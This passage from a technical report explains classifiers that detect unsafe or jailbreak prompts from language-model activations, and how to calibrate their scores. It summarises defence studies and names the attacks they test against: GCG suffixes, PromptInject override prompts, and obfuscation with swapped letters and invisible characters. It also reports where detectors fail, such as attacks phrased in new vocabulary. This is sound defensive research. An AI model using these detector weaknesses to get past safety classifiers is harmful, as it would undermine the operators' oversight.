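$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, k(x_i, x) + b, \qquad k(x_i, x) = e^{-\gamma \lVert x_i - x \rVert^2}$$

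This is equivalent to fitting a flat surface in a space with infinitely many dimensions, without computing coordinates in that space. The score is still a scaled distance from the surface, measured in the larger space. In the original space, the surface can curve and even close around an isolated group of unsafe examples.

If three examples lie on a line, with safe ones at 0 and 4 and an unsafe one at 2, no single cut separates the two classes. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, $\gamma = 0.5$ and a large $C$ gives each safe example an $\alpha$ of 0.81 and the unsafe one 1.63, with $b = -0.41$. The scores are $-1$ at 0, $+1$ at 2 and $-1$ at 4, as required, and a new point at 3 scores 0.08.

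A point at 100 scores −0.41 because it is so far from every training example that all the kernel values are practically zero, which leaves only $b$. A radial machine thus gives the same score to every text that is unlike its training data, and in this example that score falls on the safe side. A linear machine's scores can instead become more extreme the farther a text lies from the training examples. Both machines' scores are weak evidence about whether an unfamiliar text is safe.

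The constant $\gamma$ sets how far each example's influence reaches. If it is too large, the surface wraps tightly around individual training examples and the machine overfits. A radial machine also needs more arithmetic than a linear one. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, a linear machine needs 4,096 multiplications per score, and a radial machine with 2,000 support vectors needs about 8 million. Both figures are small compared with the billions of operations a language model performs for each token.

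### Unequal classes and too many dimensions

Unsafe examples are often scarce. In a training set of 100 unsafe and 9,900 safe examples, the safe ones can dominate the total loss, and the fitted surface may leave many unsafe examples on the wrong side. *Class weights* correct for this by setting a separate penalty for violations in each class. The usual "balanced" rule multiplies $C$ by $n/(2n_c)$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $n_c$ the number in the class. In this training set, the multipliers are 50 for unsafe examples and about 0.5 for safe ones, so a violation by an unsafe example is penalized 99 times as heavily as an equal violation by a safe one. The surface moves towards the safe examples, which raises both recall and the false-positive rate.

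Class weights have no effect on a support vector machine if a flat surface separates the training classes and $C$ is large, because the weights only scale the penalties for margin violations, and there are none. In the worked example, multiplying the penalty for unsafe examples by 50 would leave the new text's score at 0.5.

Complete separation is common with activations because they have so many dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, a flat surface can separate any $d + 1$ points however they are labelled, unless all the points lie on a single flat surface. The activations of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. A researcher could label 4,000 prompts by tossing a coin and find a linear classifier that has 100% training accuracy but is right only half the time on new prompts.

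Training accuracy is therefore no evidence that such a classifier works. The wide margin offers some protection against overfitting because it rules out surfaces that pass through narrow gaps between examples, and a smaller $C$ increases this protection. Developers can also collect more examples or reduce the number of coordinates, but they can only tell whether any of these measures worked by testing the classifier on examples kept out of training.

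### Logistic regression

Logistic regression fits the same kind of flat surface with a different loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$, usually with a similar penalty on the length of $w$. The table compares the two losses. A positive value of $y f(x)$ means the example is on the correct side of the surface.

| $y f(x)$ | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
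| 3 | 0 | 0.05 |

The logistic loss never reaches zero, so every training example has some effect on the decision surface, however far away it is. Unlike a support vector machine's score, the logistic regression score estimates the logarithm of the odds that the text is unsafe, so a score of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 88%. The estimate depends on the mix of safe and unsafe training examples and on the class weights. Balanced weights on data with 99 safe examples for every unsafe one raise the score by roughly $\log 99$, or 4.6. A developer who needs probabilities has good reason to start with logistic regression, because a support vector machine needs an extra step to produce them, such as Platt scaling, which the next section explains.

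Logistic regression and linear support vector machines often perform almost identically as classifiers. *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2025) trained both on prompts alone, with 240 prompts for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and 400 for Mamba-2, which processes text by recurrence instead of attention. Tensor decomposition, a compression method, first reduced the activations for each prompt to a short list of numbers. Across 24 combinations of model, layer and activation type, the two classifiers' F1 scores never differed by more than 1.6 points out of 100.

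### Class means and prototypes

A developer can also find a direction without any optimisation. Average the unsafe vectors to get $\mu_u$ and the safe ones to get $\mu_s$, and score a new text by $(\mu_u - \mu_s) \cdot x$. This *difference of means* measures how far the text lies along the line from the average safe example to the average unsafe one. If the threshold is halfway between the means, the rule flags exactly those texts that are closer to $\mu_u$ than to $\mu_s$, because

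$$\lVert x - \mu_s \rVert^2 - \lVert x - \mu_u \rVert^2 = 2(\mu_u - \mu_s) \cdot x + \lVert \mu_s \rVert^2 - \lVert \mu_u \rVert^2$$

The mean-based rule is fast and hard to overfit, but it weights every example equally, including those far from the border. If the unsafe point (3, 4) in the worked example is moved to (3, 10), farther from all the safe points, the support vector machine does not change, and (3, 2) still scores 0.5. But the unsafe mean moves to (3.33, 5.33), which is 3.35 away from (3, 2), while the safe mean is 2.69 away, so the mean-based rule now classifies the text at (3, 2) as safe.

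The rule fails here because it ignores how much the examples vary in each direction. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes this into account through the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the coordinates vary within the classes:

$$d(x, \mu) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}$$

After the move, the unsafe examples vary widely in the second coordinate, so differences in that coordinate add less to the distance. The Mahalanobis distance from (3, 2) is 1.6 to the unsafe mean and 4.6 to the safe mean, so the rule flags the text again. If both classes share one $\Sigma$, the points equally far from the two means still form a flat surface, but the matrix tilts it so that it is perpendicular to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_u - \mu_s)$ instead of $\mu_u - \mu_s$.

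In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) measured how much Mahalanobis distance improves on ordinary distance. They trained on WildGuardMix, a dataset of labelled prompts, and tested on eight sets of prompts, using the activation of the last prompt token. With the final layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average F1 was 77.2 with ordinary distance and 86.3 with Mahalanobis distance. Combining several layers, with a learned weight for each, raised it to 88.3. The best version used the open model OLMo2-7B and reached 90.2, compared with 88.9 for WildGuard, the strongest of the five guard models tested. The versions built on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all scored slightly below WildGuard.

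The covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has more than 8 million distinct entries, and estimating it from a few thousand prompts requires a correction that keeps the matrix invertible. Chrabąszcz and colleagues still found the method competitive when trained on about 1,000 prompts. A classifier based on means suits an operator who has few labels or whose policy changes often, because adding an example only requires updating an average.

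One mean per class is a crude summary if unsafe texts fall into separate groups, such as fraud and weapons. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, instead divided each class into between 4 and 12 clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a *prototype*. For a new text they computed the distance $d_h$ to the nearest harmful prototype and $d_b$ to the nearest benign one. Their score is

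$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d_h - d_b)/T}}$$

where $T$ is a constant chosen on validation data. The score is above 0.5 when the text is closer to a harmful prototype. It lies between 0 and 1, but nothing in the method makes it match actual frequencies.

Qiu and Li compared prototypes with a linear logistic classifier on the same text embeddings. They trained the classifier with balanced class weights and selected a threshold for each method on validation data.

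| Test set | What the method classifies | Test size | Classifier accuracy | Prototype accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Prompts | 8,154 | 94.43% | 94.13% |
| WildJailbreak | Prompts | 12,006 | 95.54% | 95.24% |
| BeaverTailsQA | Questions with their answers | 8,154 | 82.24% | 80.48% |

The gap is 0.30 percentage points on each of the two prompt sets, or about 24 prompts in one and about 36 in the other. On question–answer pairs it is 1.76 points, and the prototypes missed 23.1% of unsafe pairs while the classifier missed 18.6%. Qiu and Li had already used safety labels to fine-tune the embedding model to separate harmful from benign texts, so the comparison does not show that a detector can work without training. Fine-tuning alone raised the prototypes' accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 points. The prototypes did not need the classifier's extra labelled examples, so they used 66% to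 75% fewer labels overall.

The researchers also trained on one dataset and tested on another, in 12 combinations that include a fourth dataset of multi-turn attacks. The prototypes were more accurate than the logistic classifier in 8 of the 12, and by an average of 1.59 points across all 12. Qiu and Li conclude that the prototypes are more robust. But their mean AUROC was only 0.0055 higher, while their mean false-positive rate was 33% rather than 47% and their share of missed cases was 26% rather than 17%. Most of the difference therefore looks like a change of operating point, and a higher threshold on the logistic classifier might have had much the same effect.

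### Does a curved surface help?

Kadali and Papalexakis made 24 comparisons between support vector machines with radial and linear kernels. The radial kernel had a higher F1 in 8, a lower one in 10 and the same in 6. It helped most in the early layers of GPT-J, where it scored 69 and 70 and the linear kernel scored 53 and 54. In the last layer they tested, the linear kernel scored 93.3 and the radial kernel 92.1, a gap that amounts to a few prompts out of 240.

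A third method, the *random forest*, produced much larger differences. It trains many decision trees, each of which classifies an example through a series of yes-or-no tests on single coordinates, and averages their outputs. On the attention outputs of GPT-J's layer 26 it scored 94.5, while both support vector machines and logistic regression scored 77.1. The linear machine scored exactly 77.1 at all six attention layers, which suggests that it was barely using the features. The scale of the features could be the reason, since a tree's tests work equally well on large and small numbers and the paper describes no standardising step. Kadali and Papalexakis also ran the decomposition on all the prompts before splitting them for cross-validation, so the test prompts influenced the features, which may have raised all the scores. They describe the study as preliminary.

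Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026), in *AlignTree*, tested the question as part of a defence against jailbreaks. Their system classifies prompts from the protected model's own activations and combines two signals. The first is linear. Following earlier work, they computed differences between the mean activations of harmful and harmless prompts at many layers and token positions. They kept the one direction that most reliably made the model refuse when they added it to the activations, and stopped it refusing when they removed it. The system projects the last prompt token's activation at every layer onto this *refusal direction*:

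$$\text{refusal activation} = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

The second signal comes from radial support vector machines. Goren and colleagues trained one for each combination of layer and token position, using the first three and last five tokens of the prompt. This gives 256 machines for a model with 32 layers, and they kept the 16 most accurate on validation data. Platt scaling turns each machine's score into a probability. A random forest of 50 shallow trees then combines the probabilities with the refusal activations.

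A support vector machine's scores on its own training examples are overconfident, and a forest trained on those scores would give them too much weight. Goren and colleagues therefore used five-fold cross-validation, so that each machine scored only examples left out of its training.

They then removed or replaced parts of the system. Each cell below gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, first for MalwareGen, a set of requests for malicious code, and then for PromptInject, whose prompts tell the model to ignore its instructions. Although the defence classifies prompts, they judged whether an attack had succeeded from the model's responses, using GPT-4o and a list of refusal phrases.

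| Signals used | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91 / 50 | 9 / 43 | 24 / 50 |
| Refusal direction only | 89 / 52 | 5 / 44 | 21 / 54 |
| Radial machines only | 33 / 46 | 2 / 20 | 26 / 37 |
| Refusal direction and linear machines | 61 / 43 | 7 / 18 | 8 / 29 |
| Refusal direction and radial machines (AlignTree) | 4 / 41 | 5 / 18 | 10 / 40 |

On one model's malware prompts, attacks succeeded 4% of the time with radial-kernel machines and 61% with linear ones. The two versions were nearly equal on Llama, and the linear version did better on Gemma. Some of the differences are noise, because several success rates are up to 4 points higher with a filter than without one, and a filter that only blocks prompts cannot make attacks more successful. If each figure comes from 100 prompts, as the whole-number percentages suggest, the gap between 61% and 4% is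 too large to be chance, but the gap between 40% and 29% on Gemma could be.

Goren and colleagues conclude that non-linear signals improve a defence. Their results support this for the smallest of the three models, but for the other two a developer would lose little by starting with a linear support vector machine. AlignTree also did little against PromptInject on the Qwen model, where 41% of attacks still succeeded. AutoDefense, a much slower system in which several language-model agents discuss each case, stopped all of them. AlignTree refused almost no additional harmless prompts, but the harmless test prompts were science and common-sense questions, which are much easier to tell from attacks than harmless prompts that resemble them.

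### Several surfaces and small neural networks

A curved surface can also be made out of flat ones. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, treat the safe region as a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides, and call their method the Safety Polytope. Each side $k$ has its own direction $\phi_k$ and limit $\xi_k$, and a vector $z$ is safe only if it stays within every limit. In this report's convention, the decision score is the largest violation:

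$$s(z) = \max_k\,(\phi_k \cdot z - \xi_k)$$

Suppose one surface limits the first coordinate to at most 3 and another limits the second to at most 3. The point (1, 5) is 2 below the first limit and 2 above the second. Its score is 2, so the system flags it, and the operator can see which limit it exceeds.

A learned layer first turns each activation into 16,384 features, most of them zero for any given text. Training then uses a hinge loss with an adjustable margin $\kappa$ in place of 1. A safe example has to be inside every surface, so its loss includes $\max(0,\ \kappa + \phi_k \cdot z - \xi_k)$ for each surface $k$. An unsafe example only has to cross one surface, so the procedure assigns it to a single surface $k$ and includes only $\max(0,\ \kappa - \phi_k \cdot z + \xi_k)$ for that surface. By default this is the surface the example violates most, but the procedure reassigns some examples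 at random so that they are not all assigned to a few surfaces.

The alternative is a small neural network. With one hidden layer, it computes

$$f(x) = v \cdot \max(0,\ Wx + c) + d$$

where the maximum applies to each coordinate separately. Trained with the logistic loss, its score estimates the log-odds, as in logistic regression, but its surface can take almost any shape. Chen and colleagues trained both kinds of classifier on activations from the responses of three models under attack. They gave every token of a response the label of the whole response.

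| Test accuracy | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Polytope | 91.2% | 90.8% | 84.0% |
| Small network of equal size | 97.3% | 92.9% | 87.6% |
| The same with five more layers | 91.1% | 90.7% | 86.1% |

The small network was more accurate on all three models, and making it deeper did not help. The deeper network's accuracy on Llama2 had a standard deviation of 7.25 points across five training runs from different random starts. A support vector machine does not have this variation, because its training objective has no local optimum worse than the best solution.

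Chen and colleagues designed the polytope mainly for *steering*, which means altering activations during generation until they fall inside the safe region. Steering with the polytope worked far better than steering with the network, although the network was the more accurate classifier. GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a request, succeeded against Ministral-8B 1.9% of the time with polytope steering and 60.4% of the time with network steering.

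The polytope also served as an ordinary detector, replacing the model's output with "Sorry" whenever it flagged a token. This stopped nearly all attacks on Ministral, but the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to guessing. The detector raised many false alarms on ordinary questions despite its 90.8% accuracy on attack data. On the other two models, MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points.

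Separate surfaces make sense if an operator wants to know which kind of harm triggered a flag. On BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers, some surfaces specialised in harms such as kidnapping or bullying without any category labels. Increasing the number of surfaces from 1 to 40 raised Ministral's average accuracy across 14 categories of harm from 76.8% to 82.5%, although many surfaces were almost never active. A small network is better for detection alone, if there are enough examples to train it and to check that different random starts give similar results.

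### The same machine on surface text

The vectors in all these studies come from neural networks. A support vector machine can also work on plain counts of words and characters, and comparing the two approaches shows how much the results depend on the representation. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, trained linear support vector machines to detect jailbreak prompts from counts of *n-grams*, short sequences of words or characters. N-grams that are common across all prompts get less weight. The version that combines word and character n-grams uses about 20,000 features and takes 5.3 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor.

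Majhi and colleagues mixed prompts from nine public collections and split them at random into training and test sets. A support vector machine trained this way reached an F1 of 0.964, with a recall of 0.958. They then trained a second one of the same design on four of the collections and tested it on the other five. Its recall was 0.234, so it missed about 2,450 of 3,196 malicious prompts. Its precision was 0.996, but this means little because only 100 of the 3,296 test prompts were harmless. Flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 0.985.

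The support vector machine has no weights for words absent from its training data, so an attack in new vocabulary produces few of the features that mark attacks. In the same test, the n-gram stage of the researchers' pipeline, which used a different classifier on the same kind of features, confidently labeled 72% of the malicious prompts benign. Representations from a neural network should work better because they depend less on exact wording. A fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which processes words in context, detected nearly three times as many of the malicious prompts in the unfamiliar collections as the n-gram machine, but still only 66.5% of them.

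Majhi and colleagues disguised familiar prompts with swapped letters, digits in place of vowels and invisible characters. On these prompts, the support vector machine trained on n-grams had an F1 of 0.932, while Gemma's fell to 0.687. Such edits leave many short character sequences intact, but they may cause a language model's tokeniser to split an altered word into unfamiliar pieces.

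## Turning decision scores into probabilities

A support vector machine's score ranks texts from least to most suspicious. The score is a scaled distance from the decision boundary, not a probability, and its scale depends on the training settings.

The hinge loss also gives the machine little reason to distinguish a probable case from a near-certain one. Suppose that 60% of the texts at some point in the vector space are unsafe. For a score $f$ between −1 and 1, the average hinge loss there is

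$$0.6\,(1 - f) + 0.4\,(1 + f) = 1 - 0.2f$$

which is lowest at $f = 1$. If 99% of the texts are unsafe, the average is $1 - 0.98f$, which is also lowest at $f = 1$. A machine that could choose its score freely at every point would give both places the same score. The logistic loss would instead lead to the log-odds, 0.41 and 4.6. Real machines cannot choose so freely, because a flat surface forces scores to rise steadily with distance, and the share of unsafe texts usually rises with them. A developer can measure that relationship on labelled examples and use it to convert scores into probabilities.

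### Platt scaling

Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, proposed training the machine as usual and then fitting an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to its scores:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{Af + B}}$$

$A$ sets the steepness and is negative when higher scores mean more danger. The probability is 0.5 where $f = -B/A$. The sigmoid is exactly right if the scores of each class follow a normal distribution and both distributions have the same variance $\sigma^2$, as Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, point out. With class means $m_u$ for unsafe and $m_s$ for safe texts, and a base rate $\pi$, Bayes' rule gives

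$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{m_u - m_s}{\sigma^2}\,f \;-\; \frac{m_u^2 - m_s^2}{2\sigma^2} \;+\; \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

This is a straight line in $f$, and the base rate affects only its constant term.

To find $A$ and $B$, the developer minimises the log loss over labelled examples:

$$F(A,B) = -\sum_i \bigl[t_i \log p_i + (1 - t_i)\log(1 - p_i)\bigr]$$

The targets $t_i$ are not quite 1 and 0. With $N_+$ unsafe and $N_-$ safe examples, Platt set

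$$t_i = \frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2}\ \text{ for unsafe examples}, \qquad t_i = \frac{1}{N_- + 2}\ \text{ for safe ones}$$

When the scores separate the classes completely, the fit to targets of exactly 1 and 0 keeps improving as the curve gets steeper, so the curve approaches a step that assigns only probabilities of 0 and 1. The smoothed targets prevent this, and they approach 1 and 0 as the number of examples grows.

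The scores must come from examples that the machine did not train on, because its training scores are overconfident and would make the curve too steep for new texts. Platt suggested either setting aside 30% of the examples or using three-fold cross-validation. In *Balancing Predictive Relevance of Ligand Biochemical Activities*, Pecha (2021) set examples aside to calibrate linear machines that predict how drug molecules act, using 640 molecules for training, 200 for calibration and 160 for testing. Training scores can be good enough for a linear machine with a small $C$, but Pecha warns that it is hard to know when.

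### A small fit

Suppose a classifier scores eight held-out texts, giving the three unsafe ones 2, 1 and 0 and the five safe ones 0.5, −0.5, −1, −1.5 and −2. The targets are $4/5 = 0.8$ for the unsafe texts and $1/7 \approx 0.143$ for the safe ones. The fit usually starts at $A = 0$ and $B = \log\frac{N_- + 1}{N_+ + 1} = \log 1.5$, which gives every text a 0.4 probability of being unsafe. Newton's method then uses the slope and curvature of $F$ to choose each step.

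| Step | $A$ | $B$ | $p$ at score 2 | $p$ at score 0.5 | $p$ at score −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.405 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | −0.782 | 0.303 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 2 | −0.921 | 0.384 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 3 | −0.933 | 0.391 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

At the best fit, the slopes $\sum_i f_i(t_i - p_i)$ and $\sum_i (t_i - p_i)$ are both zero. After three steps they are below 0.0002. The curve crosses 0.5 at a score of 0.42, so a text on the decision surface has a probability of only 0.40.

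In *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, Lin, Lin and Weng proved that $F$ is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the global one. They also found that Platt's published code measured each step's progress with a single example's target instead of all of them, and computed $1 - p$ by subtraction, which loses most of the significant digits when $p$ is close to 1. Even after they corrected the target error, Platt's method averaged 589 overflow errors on one of their two test datasets. Their own version, which halves any Newton step that does not improve the fit enough, had none. LIBSVM, a software library for support vector machines, has included their version since release 2.6.

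### Isotonic regression and temperature scaling

*Isotonic regression* requires only that the probability never falls as the score rises, so the curve need not be S-shaped. It sorts the examples by score and gives each unsafe one the value 1 and each safe one 0. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the procedure replaces both with their average, repeating this until the values never decrease.

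In order of score, the eight texts above have the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Only the fifth and sixth are out of order, so isotonic regression replaces both with their average, 0.5. It assigns a probability of 1 to the two highest-scoring texts, where Platt scaling gave 0.81 and 0.63, but two examples are far too few to justify certainty. With thousands of examples, each step in the curve is based on many of them, and isotonic regression can fit shapes that a sigmoid cannot. Wikipedia's *Platt scaling*, citing a 2005 comparison by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, reports that isotonic regression does better than Platt scaling when there is enough data.

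*Temperature scaling* adjusts a classifier whose raw output $z$ is already an estimate of the log-odds, such as logistic regression or a neural network. It divides $z$ by a single constant $T$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

With temperature scaling, an output of 4 becomes a probability of 98% at $T = 1$ and 88% at $T = 2$. This is Platt scaling with $A = -1/T$ and $B = 0$. It needs few examples because it fits only one constant, but it cannot correct a classifier that favours one class, because an output of 0 always becomes 50%. A support vector machine's output of 0 is not defined as a probability of 50%, so full Platt scaling, which also fits $B$, is the better choice there.

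Silva Filho and colleagues show that a sigmoid works well when a classifier's probabilities are too close to 0.5, but fits poorly when they are too extreme and distorts them when they are already correct. They recommend *beta calibration* for classifiers that output a probability $p$. It fits separate weights to $\log p$ and $\log(1-p)$, plus a constant, so it can leave correct probabilities unchanged.

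### What the conversion leaves unchanged

Platt scaling with a negative $A$ and temperature scaling are both strictly increasing: a higher score always gets a higher probability. AUROC depends only on which case in each pair scores higher, so it stays the same. The decisions also stay the same if the threshold moves with the scores. For an increasing function $g$ and a threshold $\tau$,

$$f > \tau \quad \text{exactly when} \quad g(f) > g(\tau)$$

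In the small example, flagging every text with a probability above 0.5 is the same as flagging every text with a score above 0.42. Calibration therefore cannot give a detector higher recall at the same false-positive rate. Decisions change only if the operator keeps an old threshold, such as 0.5, after calibration has changed the scores.

Isotonic regression is a partial exception because it creates ties. Before the conversion, 14 of the 15 pairs of unsafe and safe texts in the example were in the right order, an AUROC of 0.933. The one wrong pair becomes a tie, which counts as half, and the AUROC rises to 0.967. This gain comes only from fitting those eight labels. A threshold also cannot separate texts that share one value, so an operator who needs a very low false-positive rate may do better to set the threshold on the original score.

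Probabilities are useful when scores from different detectors must be comparable, as when AlignTree combines its support vector machines. An operator can also add up the probabilities of unlabelled cases to estimate how many are unsafe. For example, a thousand responses with an average probability of 2% should contain about 20 unsafe ones. A later section derives a threshold from how serious each type of error is, which also requires probabilities. All of these uses fail if the probabilities are calculated with the wrong base rate.

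### Correcting for a changed base rate

Developers often train and calibrate on roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, while real traffic may contain one unsafe case in a thousand. Bayes' rule, written in odds, separates what the score says about a case from how common unsafe cases are:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P(f \mid \text{unsafe})}{P(f \mid \text{safe})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If the scores within each class keep the same distribution, the first factor on the right does not change when the base rate moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. Dividing out the old base-rate odds and multiplying by the new ones gives the corrected probability $p'$:

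$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Take a probability of 0.9 from a classifier trained on equal classes. Its odds are 9 to 1, and the old base-rate odds are 1. With one unsafe case in 1,000, the new base-rate odds are 1/999, so

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{9}{999} \approx 0.00901, \qquad p' = \frac{9}{1008} \approx 0.009$$

If 1 in 1,000 cases is unsafe, a case that looked 90% likely to be unsafe has a less than 1% chance of being unsafe. Suppose that 9% of unsafe cases and 1% of safe cases get this score. In a million cases, 90 of the 1,000 unsafe ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 safe ones then get it, so 90 of the 10,080 cases with this score are unsafe, or 0.9%.

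The correction subtracts the same constant from every case's log-odds, here $\log 999 \approx 6.9$, so the ranking of cases does not change. A case with an uncorrected probability of 0.999 has an even chance of being unsafe in the new traffic. Silva Filho and colleagues give the general rule that if the ratio of positive to negative cases was $r$ in training and is $r'$ in use, a threshold of 0.5 becomes $r/(r + r')$.

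The old base rate is the one in the data that determined the probabilities, which for Platt scaling is the calibration set. In the small example, three of the eight texts were unsafe, so the old odds are 3/5. If only one text in 1,000 is unsafe, the probability for a score of 2 falls from 81% to about 0.7%. A text would need a score of about 7.3 to reach 50%, far above any score used to fit the curve. At low base rates, an operator therefore relies on the part of the curve where there is the least data.

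The correction also assumes that safe cases in real traffic have the same distribution of scores as those in the calibration set. If the calibration set contains many hard negatives and real traffic is mostly recipes and homework, that distribution changes along with the base rate, and the formula is no longer exact. The only reliable check is then a labelled sample of real traffic.

### Measuring calibration

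*Expected calibration error* (ECE) compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies. The tester sorts $N$ cases into bins by predicted probability. Bin $b$ contains $n_b$ cases, with a mean prediction $\bar p_b$ and an actual unsafe share $\bar y_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar p_b \rvert$$

Studies of guard models usually bin examples by the model's confidence in its verdict instead of by its probability of "unsafe". A 10% probability of "unsafe" then counts as 90% confidence in "safe", and the studies measure the share of correct verdicts in each bin instead of the share of unsafe examples.

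The *Brier score* is the mean squared error of the probabilities, with $y_i = 1$ for unsafe cases and 0 for safe ones:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

If all the cases in a bin have the same predicted probability, and $\bar y$ is the base rate, the Brier score splits into three terms:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar p_b - \bar y_b)^2 \;-\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar y_b - \bar y)^2 \;+\; \bar y(1 - \bar y)$$

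The first term is the calibration error, this time squared. The second, *resolution*, measures how well the bins separate risky cases from safe ones, and the third depends only on the base rate. ECE doesn't measure resolution, so a classifier that assigns every case the base rate has an ECE of zero even though it can't tell risky cases from safe ones.

A good average can also hide large errors among the highest scores. Suppose a detector judges 100,000 responses, 100 of them unsafe:

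| Predicted probability | Responses | Unsafe | Actual unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 99,800 | 40 | 0.04% |
| 95% | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The predicted probability for the upper group is 65 percentage points too high, but that group holds only 0.2% of the responses, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.13%. An operator who trusted the predicted 95% would expect 10 false alarms among the 200 flagged responses but would get 140.

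The Brier score is 0.0017, which also looks small, but predicting 0.1% for every response, without a detector, would score better, at 0.0010. The detector does worse on this measure even though it catches 60% of the unsafe responses at a false-positive rate of 0.14%. Changing the prediction for the upper group from 95% to 30% lowers the detector's score to 0.0008.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Safety Reconstructed* that ECE's averaging hides confident mistakes, so they added a second measure, the share of all cases that a guard misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. This works on benchmarks where both classes are common, but in the example above it would be only 0.18%, because safe responses again make up most of the denominator. Comparing predictions with outcomes among the flagged cases alone is a better check here.

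### Measurements on guard models

Most of the calibration measurements discussed here come from guard models, which are closely related to probes and embedding classifiers but not the same. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on 12 datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, from MD-Judge. Several guards, including WildGuard, made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. On prompts rewritten as jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

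Liu and colleagues tested temperature scaling and two other corrections that need no retraining. *Contextual calibration* divides the guard's probabilities by those it assigns to a blank input. Llama Guard 2 assigned a blank prompt a 98.9% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 90 for every prompt. This raises a 5% probability of "unsafe" to 83%. *Batch calibration* instead divides by the guard's average probabilities over a batch of unlabelled cases.

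| Average ECE (%) | Classifies | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Prompts | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama Guard | Responses | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompts | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Responses | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| WildGuard | Prompts | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |
| WildGuard | Responses | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
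| MD-Judge | Responses | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |

None of these corrections works in every case. For a two-way verdict, a temperature changes only the steepness of the curve, while contextual and batch calibration change only its constant term, so each leaves one kind of error uncorrected. Batch calibration also removes any lean towards one class as bias, even when the lean is correct because most of the batch really is unsafe. Liu and colleagues suspect that this explains its poor results.

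The gains from temperature scaling are smaller than they appear in the table. The researchers fitted the temperature on one prompt dataset, XSTest, and used it everywhere. The prompt averages include XSTest, which accounts for 1.6 of the 2.2 points by which Llama Guard improved.

These guards are now old, and some newer ones produce better-calibrated probabilities even before correction. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, built ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter model that computes the probability that a response is harmful from a single vector representing the request, the response and any image. Its ECE was 4.3%, and scaling with a single temperature reduced that to 1.5%. Na does not say which examples were used to fit the temperature. If they were the test examples, 1.5% is an optimistic estimate of the ECE on new examples.

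ResponseGuard was well calibrated but still had an error rate of 17.2%. Probabilities that are calibrated for a single check are also too high when the system acts on the highest of many checks. When ResponseGuard rechecked a growing answer after every sentence and stopped it at the first probability above 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers.

Na compared ResponseGuard with GuardReasoner-VL, a guard with 3 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. The reasoning nearly settles the verdict before the guard gives it, and 99.8% of the guard's scores were at zero or one. When false positives were limited to 1%, GuardReasoner-VL kept only about a tenth of its recall. No calibration method can fix this. If more than 1% of safe cases share the top score, a threshold either flags them all and exceeds the limit, or flags none of them and misses every unsafe case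 with the same score. This is a single comparison by the developer of ResponseGuard, although Na notes that Chegini and colleagues reported a similar loss for reasoning models in 2025.

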